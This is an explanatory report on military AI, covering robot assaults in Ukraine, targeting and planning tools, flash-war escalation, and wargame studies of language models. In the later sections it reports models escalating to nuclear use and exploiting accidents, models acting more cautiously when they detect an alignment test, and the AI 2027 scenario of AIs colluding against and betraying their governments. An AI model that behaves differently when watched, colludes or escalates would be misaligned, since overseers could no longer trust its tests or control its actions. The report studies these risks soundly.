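In December 2024 Ukraine's 13th National Guard brigade attacked Russian positions near Kharkiv using only unmanned machines, reportedly the first offensive of its kind. Ground vehicles laid and cleared mines and fired on the defences, while drones watched from overhead and dropped bombs. Infantry then advanced and took the ground. Petraeus and Flanagan stress that people ran the whole operation. Pilots in separate places watched shared video and timed their moves manually, and the machines exchanged no information with one another.

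In the summer of 2025, two Russian soldiers near the front surrendered to robots and drones whose pilot was miles away. *'Robots don't bleed'* (Kottasová, Tarasova-Markina and Butenko, 2026) quotes the unit's commander, Mykola Zinkevych, who believes no earlier force had stormed a position and taken prisoners this way. President Zelensky announced a similar first in April 2026 and may have meant the same operation. Officials did not say where the operation he announced took place, and Newsmax's *Zelenskyy* (2026) notes that nobody could verify the claim independently.

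The largest reported case came on 28 October 2026, near the town of Lyman. Russian military channels said that Ukraine sent 28 ground robots against Russian positions: 18 with pairs of anti-tank grenade launchers, two with automatic grenade launchers and eight packed with explosives. The channels also said that Russian drones destroyed the robots. Defence24's *28 robots for an assault* (2026) treats the number and the outcome as unconfirmed, since the Ukrainian command had not commented by 6 November. *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (Axe, 2026) presents the clash as robots fighting robots.

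Channel 24's *Первый в истории штурм с использованием исключительно роботов* reports that operators controlled the Ukrainian vehicles remotely, and the small Russian drones normally have pilots too. If the reports are right, the opposing machines met with no soldier nearby, but people on both sides were still driving and flying them.

Ukraine's ground robots completed a record 31,398 missions in October 2026, more than four times January's total, and the vast majority were simple logistics runs, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026). Their combat record is mixed. Ukraine's Third Army Corps says that one robot with a machine gun held off a Russian advance for 45 days, with light maintenance and a fresh battery charge every two days. Robert Tollast, of the Royal United Services Institute in London, told Kottasová and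 colleagues that robots would probably struggle to hold territory, much like tanks without infantry.

Remote control is also less reliable on the ground than in the air, because slopes and vegetation block more of the radio signal. Channel 24 therefore expects larger robot assaults to need either fibre-optic cables or more AI on board. Some commanders of these machines don't welcome more AI. Zinkevych wants a person to make the final decision, because he doubts that AI can reliably tell friend from foe. Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, has warned that uncontrolled development of AI could make people lose control of weapons, according to Censor.NET's *Ukraine is already successfully intercepting ’Shahed’ drones*.

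### Planning and targeting tools

AI has been entering headquarters since at least 2017, when the Pentagon started Project Maven to help analysts who had far more drone video than they could watch. Most such tools use two techniques, according to an essay from the Hoover Institution. Object recognition finds objects in images, such as a tank, and pattern-finding in large collections of data can connect reports that analysts would not have had time to compare. A language model lets an officer ask for the results in plain English. Systems that combine these techniques and offer recommendations are called decision-support systems.

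*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) lists several AI systems that armies had deployed or demonstrated by 2024. The United States was using Maven and a related system at its 18th Airborne Corps, and Israel was using Lavender, which marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. Developers had demonstrated Defense Llama, an American language model for military staffs, and ChatBIT, its Chinese counterpart, but neither was yet in regular use.

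Maven speeds up targeting but can misidentify targets. Researchers at Georgetown University reported in 2024 that about 20 people using Maven at the 18th Airborne Corps could match the targeting work of some 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. One operator told Bloomberg that year that he could approve 80 targets an hour with Maven and 30 without it. But the software correctly identified a tank about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30 per cent in snow.

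Simmons-Edler and colleagues call this weakness brittleness, meaning that a model's performance can drop sharply in conditions that differ from its training data, even if a person would barely notice the difference. They add that the failures are hard to detect because nobody can fully trace how the model reached its answer. A general who moved his corps from a forest to a desert might therefore lose some of his targeting ability without knowing it.

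Some simpler tools do better. Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones, recognises drones by their sound from up to 4.8 kilometres away and reports them within 12 seconds. The Decoder puts its false-alarm rate at 1.6 per cent. Another Ukrainian system, Griselda, transcribes and sorts intercepted Russian messages, and its founder claims it replaces 99 per cent of the human work. Both systems do a narrow task that people can check, and neither recommends decisions to commanders.

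America's allies have followed. In 2025 NATO bought a version of Maven for the headquarters that runs its operations. The same year, Britain tested a targeting network called Asgard during an exercise in Estonia, aiming to cut the time between finding a target and striking it from hours to minutes. These programmes speed up targeting, as the American trial in Arizona did in 2020, but they do not set a campaign's objectives.

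Planning tools come closer to a general's work. In March 2025 the Pentagon hired Scale AI, the company behind Defense Llama, to build Thunderforge, a system that drafts plans and tests them in simulations for American headquarters in the Pacific and Europe. Those headquarters work at the operational level and above. Under the arrangement, officers decide which plan to use.

In experiments in 2025, the US Air Force gave the same tactical problems to several such programs and several human teams. The programs answered in seconds. In one trial, assessors judged 97 per cent of the best program's solutions workable, compared with 48 per cent of the human teams' solutions, which took about 19 minutes each. The software had done less well in an earlier round. Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the project, said afterwards that it had produced more options, faster, but that not all were viable.

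This is the best evidence so far that software can beat a staff at part of its job, and Riley's allies should take it seriously. But somebody had already defined each problem, and assessors could compare the answers with known tactics. The Air Force also compared the best program with people in general, which slightly favors the program.

Decision-support tools leave the decision with an officer, but a list of three options has already excluded all the others, so how much control he has depends on how carefully he examines what the software gives him. The Hoover essay describes a design that would leave him even less control. An AI agent told to establish air superiority would break the goal into tasks and direct many other systems to carry them out. Planning an air campaign is operational work, so the agent would take over much of what an air commander does. The essay proposes this design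 as a way to remove slow humans from the process, not as a system that any air force uses.

The essay also explains that armies hold back because war keeps producing situations unlike those in a model's training data. It therefore concludes that people must keep so much control that the machine can become "more a hindrance than an asset".

### Two contests between machines

Machines have competed against each other without human help in two contests run by DARPA. The first was the Cyber Grand Challenge, which ended in Las Vegas in August 2016. Seven teams each supplied a program and a supercomputer to run it on, and they could not intervene once the final began. The machines had to defend copies of the same software, which was new to all of them. They searched it for flaws, repaired their own copies and wrote attacks on their rivals' copies.

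A referee program scored 96 short rounds. Machines earned points for keeping their software secure and for successful attacks, but lost points if the software stopped working. Installing a repair took the software out of service for a round, so a machine had to decide whether the danger of an attack justified the interruption. Mayhem, built by a company from Carnegie Mellon University, won the $2 million first prize even though it stopped working properly during the contest. It then came last in a tournament against 14 teams of human hackers.

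DARPA had made the problem much easier than real hacking. The software ran on an isolated network and a stripped-down operating system with only seven basic functions, where a normal one has hundreds. In a later DARPA competition, which finished in 2025, AI systems had to find and repair flaws in real software, but they did not attack each other. AI has become far better at hacking since Mayhem came last, so that result doesn't show how a machine would do today.

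The second contest was the AlphaDogfight Trials of August 2020, which Husain cited as evidence of where AI was heading. Eight companies and research groups entered programs that flew simulated F-16s, first against opponents that Johns Hopkins University had written and then against each other. Heron Systems, a small company, beat the much larger Lockheed Martin in the final. Heron's program then beat an experienced Air Force pilot by five fights to none.

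The simulated aircraft carried only guns, and the program knew exactly where its opponent was at every moment. It also attacked head-on at very close range, which Air Force training rules forbid because the aircraft could collide. A collision in a simulation harms no one. The program had learned to win under these conditions, and an air force would want it trained under different ones before letting it fly.

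DARPA then moved to real aircraft. AI programs first flew a modified F-16 in December 2022, and in September 2023 one flew practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. Safety pilots sat in the AI's aircraft and never had to take over. DARPA did not say who won. The tests showed that such software can obey safety rules at high speed, which matters more to a commander than winning every simulated dogfight.

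Both contests came close to a war between machines, with no human decisions once the fighting started. But the organisers had written the rules, kept the score and set when each contest would end. They had also chosen the objective, so neither contest tested whether a machine can decide what is worth fighting for. In war, an opponent may attack the other side's power supply, pretend to surrender or bring in an ally, and no referee ends the fight when one side has clearly won.

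### The AI commander

China has run the best-known experiment with an AI in supreme command. In June 2024 the South China Morning Post reported that researchers at the Joint Operations College of China's National Defence University had built an "AI commander" for large computer wargames. The college wanted to repeat the exercises many times, and senior officers had little time to play the top commander, so the AI took their place. It identified threats, drew up plans and made the main decisions for the simulated force without human intervention.

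The researchers tried to reproduce a human general rather than surpass one. They gave the program the default personality of a calm, experienced strategist, which they could adjust to imitate other types of commander. They also limited its memory, so it lost older knowledge when the memory was full. This is useful for studying how different generals might handle the same campaign, but copying human weaknesses does not fit the aim of building the superior machine mind that Chen Hanghui and the advocates of hyperwar envisioned.

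In the simulation, the AI had the authority to direct a whole force, but it had no responsibility, because it commanded no real troops and nothing depended on the result. The Communist Party insists on controlling the army itself, and the same newspaper reported that Chinese rules did not allow AI to command real forces. The wargame also left out much of the job as Riley describes it, such as advising a government, persuading allies and keeping the trust of frightened soldiers. Even for the tasks it did include, a victory would have shown only that the AI understood the simulator.

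In 2025 a group at Xi'an Technological University claimed that a system based on DeepSeek, a Chinese language model, could assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, while human planners would need 48 hours. The comparison is hard to believe as stated, because the planners would have to assess one scenario about every 17 seconds without sleeping. Assessing many scenarios quickly may still help a staff, but the speed is not evidence that the assessments are right.

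None of this amounts to an AI-led force. Outsiders cannot rule out that a government is hiding an experiment. But in Ukraine, where both armies have the strongest reasons to automate and outside observers watch closely, generals still run the campaigns. The Third Army Corps fought a four-stage operation near Lyman in 2026 in which robots fired on Russian positions and then blew themselves up inside the fortifications. Heavy drones carried some of the robots behind Russian lines. According to Defence24, the operation regained 277 square kilometres. Brigadier General Andriy Biletsky commanded the corps, and robots made up a small part of his force.

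### The next step for the advocates

Petraeus and Flanagan believe that the present stage will be short. They write that "the side that waits for human approval before acting will lose." They expect autonomous aircraft, ground vehicles and sensors to form units that coordinate among themselves, at first the size of a platoon and later a battalion. These units would adapt to events and choose among permitted actions from launch, not only after jamming had cut their link to human operators.

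In Petraeus and Flanagan's scheme, the commander does most of his work before the battle. He specifies the area, the time limit, the permitted targets and the conditions for calling off the attack. For example, he might let the machines strike armoured vehicles in one corridor but require a person to confirm any target within 500 metres of a hospital or school. During the mission he watches, and he can redirect or stop the machines while communications last. Petraeus and Flanagan insist that human command "will never disappear" and that people should keep decisions about escalation, although they accept that opposing autonomous systems could escalate a fight within minutes without anyone intending it.

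This forecast is about tactics on its face, but it may also reach the work of generals, because Petraeus and Flanagan expect autonomous units to coordinate with each other at machine speed. A lieutenant-colonel usually commands a battalion, and Riley's generals begin two ranks higher, with a brigade. A brigade commander coordinates battalions, and a division commander coordinates brigades. If machines can coordinate battalions and the side that waits for people will lose, it is not obvious why the same pressure would stop there. Petraeus and Flanagan answer that only people can judge whether a strike serves the political purpose of a war. That is a good reason to keep a general, but he would have to express his judgement in advance, as instructions for situations he had not yet seen.

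The US military is some way from testing the idea. The Pentagon's Replicator programme promised thousands of autonomous systems by the middle of 2025 and delivered hundreds. In March 2026, by Petraeus and Flanagan's account, the United States had no joint doctrine for autonomous formations and had assigned no major command to write one. Revising core doctrine normally takes at least 15 months, while Ukrainian units update their drone software every two weeks. Petraeus and Flanagan fear that China, which is investing heavily in AI for command, will be first. The Chinese military has also published doctrine on corrupting the data and disrupting the algorithms that an enemy's AI relies on, so a machine that replaced a brigade staff would face opponents prepared to deceive it.

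## Could machine forces escalate a war before people can stop it?

A machine that an enemy can deceive on purpose can also misread an innocent event. If the enemy's machines then respond to the mistake, the two automated forces could turn a standoff into a battle in the time it takes an officer to look at a screen. Such an escalation is called a flash war, and none has happened. Computer programs have caused similar spirals in markets, and language models have often escalated simulated crises, but no experiment has shown opposing forces escalating faster than their commanders could intervene.

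### How a flash war would start

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) is one of the fullest early accounts of how machine forces could escalate a conflict before people can stop it. Jürgen Altmann, a physicist, and Frank Sauer, a political scientist, both belonged to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, and their article argues for a ban on autonomous weapons. They imagine a political crisis in which two states have deployed swarms close to each other. Each swarm's software has to react to signs of an attack within a split second, because a swarm that waits may not survive to fire back.

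Suppose two swarms patrol opposite sides of a strait, and State A's software misclassifies sunlight glinting off the water as the flame of a rocket. A's drones scatter and jam the nearest radars. Nobody has fired yet, but State B's software treats jamming as the start of an attack and shoots down the drones responsible. A's software counts this as confirmation that the flash was a rocket, so A's swarm attacks the ships that B's drones came from. An officer on each side now looks at a screen, where A's records show that B fired a rocket and B's records show that A began jamming without provocation.

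Only the first step was an error. After that, both programs followed rules that a careful officer might have approved. The fight would have stopped if B's software had tolerated the jamming for a while, or if someone in A's headquarters had had five minutes to check the flash.

Neither state could have found the problem by testing because, as Altmann and Sauer point out, a military can't rehearse this kind of interaction without access to the other side's software. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that escalation could begin without an AI deciding to start a war, if automated systems and people react to each other with incomplete information and errors look like deliberate acts.

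Competition for speed discourages such pauses. Scharre, who helped popularise the idea of a flash war, has argued that faster reactions may decide a battle between swarms.

Distance limits how quickly machine forces can escalate a war. A small drone flying at 30 metres a second takes 33 seconds to cover one kilometre and more than half an hour to cover 60. If the forces were 60 kilometres apart and each waited for an attack to arrive before responding, people would have time to intervene between attacks. A flash war is more likely at close range, in cyberspace, or where software responds to a launch instead of an impact. It also requires both sides to have autonomous weapons, a condition Altmann and Sauer accept for the mechanism they describe.

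### The $23.7 million textbook

In April 2011, two booksellers' programs followed reasonable rules that together produced absurd prices. Michael Eisen, a biologist at the University of California, Berkeley, noticed that two sellers on Amazon were asking about $1.7 million and $2.2 million for new copies of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook. He tracked the prices each day and worked out the rules behind them.

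One seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times its rival's, which made its copy slightly cheaper. The second seller's program set its price at about 1.2706 times the first seller's. Eisen guessed that the second seller did not own the book and needed a margin because it planned to buy the first seller's copy if anyone placed an order.

Multiplying the two numbers gives 1.268, so prices rose by almost 27 per cent each time both programs updated. The prices Eisen recorded fit this calculation. The more expensive copy cost $2,198,177.95 on 8 April, and ten daily rounds of growth at that rate bring it to $23.7 million. On 18 April it cost $23,698,655.93. A copy that started at $135 would have taken about 51 days to reach that price.

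If the second seller had multiplied by 1.001 instead, the product of the two multipliers would have been 0.9993 and both prices would have fallen slowly. The fault was in how the two programs combined, so neither seller could have found it by inspecting its own program. Nobody bought the book, and one of the sellers eventually cut its price to about $106.

The sellers had weeks to notice because the programs updated once a day. At 27 per cent a round, a price grows a thousandfold in 29 rounds. That takes a month at one round a day and half a minute at one round a second.

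### Richardson's condition

Lewis Fry Richardson, an English physicist and Quaker who had driven ambulances in the First World War, had already found the general rule while studying arms races. He assumed that each state adds weapons in response to its opponent's weapons, cuts back because of the burden of its own, and has some standing grievance that makes it arm regardless. If *x* and *y* are the two states' levels of armament, then:

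Rate of change of *x* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

Rate of change of *y* = *lx* − *by* + *h*

Here *k* and *l* are the rates at which the two states react to each other, *a* and *b* are the rates at which they restrain themselves, and *g* and *h* are their grievances. If *y* goes up by one unit and stays there, *x* eventually settles *k*/*a* units higher. Each unit of that rise in *x* then pushes *y* up by *l*/*b*. One complete exchange therefore multiplies the original increase by *kl*/*ab*. If *kl* is greater than *ab*, each increase is larger than the last and the race grows without limit. The booksellers' two multipliers correspond to *k*/*a* and *l*/*b*.

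| State A's reaction divided by its restraint | State B's reaction divided by its restraint | Product | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | Settles |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | Settles |
| 2 | 0.6 | 1.2 | Grows |
| 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.21 | Grows |

In the second row, State A answers every threat with twice as much force, but State B is restrained enough to prevent escalation. In the third, State B still responds with less force than it receives, but the conflict escalates anyway. Escalation depends on how both sides respond, so a government cannot predict it by checking only whether its own software overreacts.

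Automation could change whether the stability condition holds, as well as how fast the forces react. Suppose both forces react ten times faster while their governments restrain them at the old pace, because ministers still need a day to meet. Then *k* and *l* each rise tenfold, so *kl* rises a hundredfold while *ab* stays the same. Two very stable forces could become unstable without anyone adopting a more aggressive policy. Engineers could offset this by automating restraint too, for instance by limiting how many missiles a ship may fire without fresh orders.

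Richardson wrote the equations for military budgets, which change over years. They fitted the arms race of 1909 to 1913 well, but later scholars who tested them on other arms races got mixed results. Nobody has measured the reaction rates of two opposing swarms, so the equations cannot predict whether a particular standoff would keep escalating. Real forces also run out of ammunition, so the escalation would eventually stop, though perhaps only after the fleets had sunk.

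### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell by almost 1,000 points, or about 9 per cent. It recovered much of the loss within about 20 minutes. American regulators traced the crash to an already unsettled market and a program that a fund manager was using to sell $4.1 billion of futures contracts. The program was set to account for 9 per cent of trading volume, whatever the price.

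High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and quickly resold them to one another. This increased the trading volume, so the fund manager's program sold faster. In one 14-second period, the high-frequency traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings.

Then an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Prices steadied and began to rise. Afterwards, the exchanges cancelled thousands of trades made at ridiculous prices, some as low as a penny a share, and regulators introduced new trading halts for individual shares. Seven years later, Altmann and Sauer reported that small crashes and interventions still happened daily.

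The five-second pause worked because the exchange could impose it on everybody at once. No similar authority can pause both sides in a war. A navy might program its drones to stop shooting for five seconds when a fight grew too quickly, but the enemy's drones could use those seconds to destroy them. Nobody can undo the sinking of a ship, either. Altmann and Sauer considered an agreement between leading states to limit encounters between swarms, but thought it unlikely because the states would lose too much military capability.

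Navinder Sarao, a trader working from his parents' house in London, also contributed to the crash. He later admitted to placing large orders that he intended to cancel, which misled other traders' programs about demand. An enemy, or a third country that wanted two rivals to fight, could feed false signals to military software in the same way.

### A war game with autonomous forces

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) describes a war game that RAND, an American research organisation, used to explore the problem. The game was set in East Asia in a near future where autonomous systems were common, and involved the United States, China, Japan and the two Koreas. Players could choose how much autonomy to give their systems. At one stage, systems on autonomous settings reacted with force to a situation the players had not anticipated, and the crisis escalated although nobody had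 intended it to.

Players also used the settings to send messages. Giving machines more freedom to fire showed resolve, much as moving troops to a border does. But a state that does this to frighten its opponent also weakens its own restraint, which in Richardson's terms brings both states closer to a spiral of escalation.

RAND's evidence comes from one game with hypothetical machines, whose behaviour depended on what the organisers and players assumed about autonomous weapons. The game makes inadvertent escalation easier to picture, but a government cannot use it to estimate how likely such escalation is.

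### Language models in charge, 2024

By 2024, researchers could test real software instead of imagined machines, though it was software of a different kind. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had language models run eight fictional nations, which were named after colours and had histories loosely based on real countries. In each simulation, the same model played all eight. Each simulation lasted 14 turns, with each turn representing a day. On each turn, a nation could exchange messages and take up to three other actions. Its 27 options ranged from peace talks to a full nuclear attack. A separate model then described the consequences.

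Rivera and colleagues tested five models in three situations: one with no initial conflict, one after an invasion and one after a cyberattack. They ran each model ten times in each situation and scored every action. De-escalation earned −2 points, posturing 4, non-violent escalation 12, violent escalation 28 and nuclear escalation 60. With no initial conflict, GPT-3.5's average score rose from about 10 to 26. All the models tended to build up their armed forces, although they could have disarmed.

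Nuclear attacks were rare. GPT-4 and Claude 2 launched none, and they made up roughly 0.1 to 0.2 per cent of actions by GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. For a version of GPT-4 without the usual training in safety and following instructions, the figure was about 7 per cent, and the model once gave "We have it! Let's use it" as its reason.

The scoring exaggerates the trend, because a nation needs two peaceful acts to cancel one act of posturing. Most of the increases between the beginning and end of the simulations were not statistically significant. Escalation came in jumps, which is the more important result for flash war. In some runs with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the score rose by more than half in a single turn, and Rivera and colleagues found no reliable pattern that a supervisor could have used as a warning.

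Their experiment had no human players. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared people with models by giving the same crisis to 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, and to three OpenAI models. In the scenario, an American carrier group faced a crowd of Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. Each team first recommended rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. The president then used the weapon regardless of the team's advice. It misfired and killed Chinese militiamen, and the team had to recommend what to do next. This is close to the first step of a flash war, except that the team had time to talk.

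GPT-3.5 matched the experts on 16 of 21 possible actions, choosing each about as often as they did. GPT-4 matched them on ten and GPT-4o on nine. The models chose to hold fire unless fired upon more often than the experts did, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o also chose more often to let the AI weapon select targets. When the researchers added the president's priorities, which included avoiding escalation, GPT-3.5 became more likely to fire on the Chinese boats.

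Even human teams that began with de-escalation took aggressive action after the accident 65 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for GPT-4 and 86 per cent for GPT-4o. The margins of error were about ten points either way, so the difference between people and GPT-4 may be due to chance.

Lamparth and colleagues found a clearer difference in how the models argued. The models simulated a discussion among six advisers, who made short statements and hardly ever disagreed. Describing all the advisers as strict pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change the decisions. A general would have learned very little from such a model about how an unusual enemy might behave.

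All these models are now obsolete, so the 2024 experiments are useful mainly for their methods and as a record of how early the problem appeared.

### Nuclear crises, 2026

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models and let the crises run much longer. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played once against itself. On every turn, both sides announced what they would do, then secretly and simultaneously chose their actual moves from 30 options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

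At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. When one side threatened or used nuclear weapons, its opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time. The models never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing badly. The mildest thing any of them did was return to the starting position.

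Payne also built accidents into the game. Occasionally, the computer replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one and told only that model. The opponent saw the act and had to guess the intention behind it. Accidents occurred in 86 per cent of the games. Some models then tried to exploit their own accidents, reasoning that the opponent would now think them reckless and might back down. According to the main text, GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, and the last step was an accident both times, although some of the paper's footnotes describe that step as the model's choice. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once.

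Deadlines had a large effect. GPT-5.2 lost all its open-ended games against the other models, usually because it held back while its opponent escalated. In games with a deadline, it won 75 per cent, and its median peak escalation rose from 175 to 900 on a scale where 1,000 is all-out nuclear war. This matters for flash war because an automated battle would impose very short deadlines. But the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, involving threats to a regime or fear of a first strike, and Payne accepts that he can't completely separate the deadline's effect from the scenario's.

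There were no human players for comparison, so the game might have contributed as much as the models did to the rate of nuclear use. In the scenarios, some leaders were told that their opportunity might never return, and the game rewarded winning. Experts playing under the same rules might also have used nuclear weapons often.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used separate scenarios instead of a continuing crisis, which allowed a much larger sample. CSIS and Scale AI, the developer of Thunderforge, produced the research. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, half of them about escalation. Eight models answered every version of every question five times, for about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers in which a model chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese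 models.

Most of those answers were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose actual nuclear use most often, at 1.9 per cent, but it was also the model most likely to choose no escalation, so a minister who looked only at its usual behaviour would think it the safest of the eight models.

Jensen and colleagues found that a model gave the same answer all five times to only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. The researchers shuffled the options between attempts but kept the facts of the crisis the same. Such inconsistency would make a machine commander hard for its own side to supervise and for the enemy to predict. Seven of the eight models were also most likely to choose nuclear options when advising North Korea, so the answers depended partly on the country's name.

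### What role-play can show

In these experiments, a language model writes what a leader might do in a story, with no real consequences if it is wrong. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) showed that adding a single sentence hinting at what the reader wants can change the model's answer.

One researcher asked 20 recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, how willing they would be to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100. He varied the forecasts of success, public support, casualties and cost. Half the time, he first told the model that he was testing its alignment with human values. When he did, average willingness was 7.3, compared with 20.7 when he didn't. It fell for every model, and for Gemini 3.1 Pro it fell from 26.8 to almost zero.

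The sentence also changed which factor influenced the models most. Without it, the chance of success had the largest influence on 17 of the 20 models, but with it, civilian casualties had the largest influence on 12. Chupilkin does not conclude that the models were being deceptive, and he notes that his sentence was unusually blunt. But if a model behaves better when it detects a test of its values, its test results will make it look safer than it is.

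A model that recognises a war game may instead escalate because characters in war games usually do, and then behave more cautiously with real missiles. So neither the 95 per cent in Payne's games nor the 7.3 in Chupilkin's test is an estimate of how often an AI commander would start a nuclear war.

Role-play can still show that a behaviour is possible. If a military claimed that its language model would never recommend a nuclear strike, one such recommendation in a simulation would refute the claim, even after a thousand peaceful runs. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) says that no existing method can verify whether an advanced model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation. It concludes that two countries could sign an arms control agreement in good faith and still be unable to rely on it if each used its own model to help make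 decisions.

None of the simulations tests the last part of flash war, a loop that runs faster than human review. The models took turns, and the game did not advance until they had moved. The software in a swarm would need to react in milliseconds, so it probably would not be a language model. The experiments show how a machine adviser or commander might choose to escalate over days, while the market cases show how simple programs can escalate at high speed without making such a choice. A test of flash war would have to run two independently designed military systems against each other at full speed while human supervisors tried to intervene, and nobody has published such a test.

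### Evidence for restraint

Unmanned weapons may also make some crises easier to contain. "Wargame of Drones" (2022), by the American political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg, describes experimental war games in which teams of people with national security experience faced similar crises after losing either a drone or a crewed aircraft. Teams that lost a drone, and so had no dead pilot to avenge or prisoner to rescue, chose milder responses than teams that lost a crewed aircraft.

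Governments have behaved in the same way. In June 2019, Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz. President Trump prepared to attack Iranian targets but called off the strike at a late stage. He said the strike might have killed 150 people, which would not have been proportionate to shooting down an unmanned aircraft.

This evidence about drones is good, but it applies less well to flash war. In Lin-Greenberg's games, and in Washington in 2019, people decided how to respond, and they cared that nobody had died. Software would treat the loss of a drone as less serious only if someone had written that into its rules. A commander would have some reason to leave such a rule out, because an enemy who knew about it could destroy the drones one by one.

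Cheap, crewless weapons may also cause more incidents. Lin-Greenberg found that people were more willing to send drones on risky missions, and Altmann and Sauer argue that cheap swarms would make surprise attacks more tempting, because swarms risk few soldiers and are hard to stop. Nobody knows how much more common drones would make incidents, or how much less likely each incident would be to lead to war. With five times as many incidents, the total risk of war would halve if each were a tenth as likely to lead to war, but would rise to two and a half times its original level if each were half as likely.

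*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) reaches a similarly mixed judgement about wars in which great powers support opposing local forces. An autonomous weapon might misidentify its target and hit a great power's troops. But AI could also improve early warning and help governments manage a crisis, and the Cold War rivals repeatedly calmed dangerous confrontations. The paper tentatively concludes that AI is somewhat likely to make a war between great powers more probable, but leaves the counterarguments unresolved.

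Cold War leaders needed time to keep crises from escalating. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Kennedy and Khrushchev had 13 days. Near the end, Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 and killed its pilot. American plans called for an attack on the missile site responsible, and an automated system following them would have carried it out. Kennedy held back, and the crisis ended the next day.

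### Two invented wars

Two pieces of fiction by AI researchers extend the argument beyond the evidence, and they end in opposite ways. In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) tell several stories in which almost everybody dies, which they present as possibilities to avoid, not as forecasts.

In one story, robots make countries more self-sufficient, so trade shrinks and governments have less to lose from a war. Millions of drones guard disputed borders. At first people command them remotely, but AI gradually takes over because it coordinates them better. Governments program the drones to attack immediately if an intruder crosses a red line, and leaders tighten these rules during negotiations to look tough. Eventually one violation provokes a counterattack that crosses a deeper red line on the other side, which provokes a larger counterattack.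 The machines can keep fighting as people die, and the war spreads until it has killed nearly everyone.

The story begins with Richardson's condition, with the restraint removed. Its ending is harder to believe, because Critch and Tsimerman do not explain how border drones would kill most of the people in cities thousands of kilometres away. The most plausible detail is that leaders have time to reverse the automated policies, but doing so is difficult and would make them look weak. So people might fail to stop a machine war even if it moved slowly enough for them to follow.

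The second story is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025. In one of its two endings, superintelligent American and Chinese AIs direct an enormous military build-up and then negotiate a peace treaty. They persuade their governments to accept it and to let them jointly design a new AI to enforce it. But the new AI serves the two that designed it, and it later wipes out humanity. In the other ending, the American AI is loyal to its makers, but the Chinese AI betrays its government for a share of the resources in space.

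A standard argument about war explains why such AIs might make a deal. Suppose two sides both want something worth 100, each has an even chance of winning a war over it, and each would lose 20 by fighting, whoever wins. Fighting is worth 30 to each side on average, so both would prefer any division that gives each more than 30. The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1995 that human states miss such bargains mainly because they hide their strength and can't trust each other to keep promises. Two AIs that could inspect each other's software, or build a system to enforce the deal on both, might overcome both problems.

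There is little evidence from current models that opposing AIs would make peace with each other. In Payne's games they never made a concession, but the rules gave them a reason to win and no way to merge their interests. *AI 2027* also requires machines far more capable than today's, both with goals of their own. But it shows that Riley's warning depends on the assumption that AI-led forces on opposite sides would remain enemies. If they made peace, people could lose control of both armies without any fighting.

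## Would a war between machines be beyond the law?

Even if people lost control of both armies, the law of war would still bind the governments that deployed them. The law assumes that humans control the fighting but does not clearly require them to. Courts could punish people who knowingly deployed a dangerous machine commander, but if the machine made a genuine error, there might be nobody to convict.

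### The rules that already apply

International humanitarian law binds states and people, whatever weapons they use. Its main rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Russia, China, Britain and Ukraine have joined it. The United States has not ratified it but accepts its core protections for civilians as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the treaty.

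*Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, a resolution the UN General Assembly adopted in December 2025 by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions, affirms that this law applies to autonomous weapons. Such resolutions are not binding, but governments that oppose new rules often argue that the existing ones are enough, and so accept that the law applies.

Four duties matter most here:

- *Distinction.* Under Article 48, the parties to a conflict must always distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military ones, and direct their operations only at military objectives. Article 51 prohibits indiscriminate attacks, including attacks with a weapon that nobody can aim at a specific military objective.
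- *Proportionality.* Article 51 also prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated".
- *Precautions.* Under Article 57, those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to check that the target is military, choose means that limit harm to civilians, and call off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian or the harm would be excessive.
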